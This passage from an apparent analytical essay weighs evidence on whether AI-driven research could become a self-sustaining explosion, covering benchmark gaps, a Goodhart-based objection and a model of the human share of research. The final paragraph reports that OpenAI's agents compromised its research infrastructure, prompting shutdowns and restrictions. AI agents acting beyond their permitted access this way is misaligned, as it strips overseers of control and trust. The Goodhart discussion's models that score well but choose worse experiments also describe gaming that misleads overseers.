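Nearly all of this evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results and developers can train on them. Results outside those fields are less impressive. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of AI research, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

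Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, bases a general objection on this gap. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) He thinks AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that most jobs give them nothing to practise on. The internet contains the code that programmers wrote, but only descriptions of how people negotiate a treaty or run a company. An AI that has read all the strategy advice for a board game may still play it badly. He argues that learning more from each example wouldn't help where there are no examples.

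Reed also thinks AI companies can't simulate the missing experience. Automated researchers in a sealed data centre would have to judge each new model by tests they had designed themselves, for skills that neither they nor the model had ever used. Some of the information also doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows which product customers will prefer until somebody offers it. Reed expects such a loop to produce excellent test scores but much less real ability, and he thinks broader skills will arrive only as companies use AI across the economy.

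The best reply is that an explosion in AI research could come before broad ability. AI research can be tested directly, by checking whether a new training method produces a model that performs better on unseen problems. The research loop could find a better way of learning without teaching a model any particular job, such as running a company. The resulting model could then learn a new job within days of being given it. Humans can similarly learn calculus, even though their brains evolved without any practice at it.

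Reed considers this reply and asks how the researchers could tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems, which evolution had. That is a serious difficulty but perhaps not a decisive one, because researchers can test learning with anything the model hasn't seen before, such as an invented programming language or an unfamiliar game. AI companies also already have customers, whose complaints provide feedback that no benchmark does.

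His objection is therefore more about what an explosion would produce than about whether AI research could speed itself up. It still matters for that speedup wherever research depends on judgement, as the failed evaluations suggest. A model that picks worse experiments but scores better on tests could waste a lot of expensive computing before anyone noticed.

### A loop with people in it

AI can speed up research without making the faster pace self-sustaining. Suppose β is 0.5 and software efficiency normally doubles every eight months with the usual growth in staff and chips. If AI then doubles the pace once and contributes nothing more, the pace falls to about 1.4 times the old rate after a year and 1.2 times after two, because faster progress uses up ideas sooner. AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the doubled pace. If Anthropic has kept up twice its old rate for a year, AI's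 contribution was probably still rising, which is more informative than the doubling itself.

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies only when AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, doubling A doubles only the AI part. Suppose the two kinds of work simply add up and AI does a share s of the total. Then

φ = 1 + sλ − β

and the feedback can shorten the doublings only if s is larger than 1/r. With r = 1.2, AI must do more than 83 percent of the useful work. With r = 2, half is enough, and if r is below 1, no share is.

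OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to one human workday would put s at 76 percent if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, and at about 51 percent if it were worth a third as much. Cotra's tenfold speed-up would put Anthropic at 90 percent. If r = 1.2, OpenAI would be below the threshold for sustaining an explosion and Anthropic would be above it. These shares are not measurements, but they suggest that the feedback loop could already be near the threshold at one company and well below it at another. That would be consistent with Google finding no speed-up.

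However, total research output isn't just the sum of human and AI work. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide which models to scale up. Planning at that level is a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents write. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If nothing can replace these human decisions, they will limit the whole loop, as the human tasks do in Tadepalli's model.

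As long as people make those decisions, they can also slow the loop down. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the following week the number of chips assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59 percent. Experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips.
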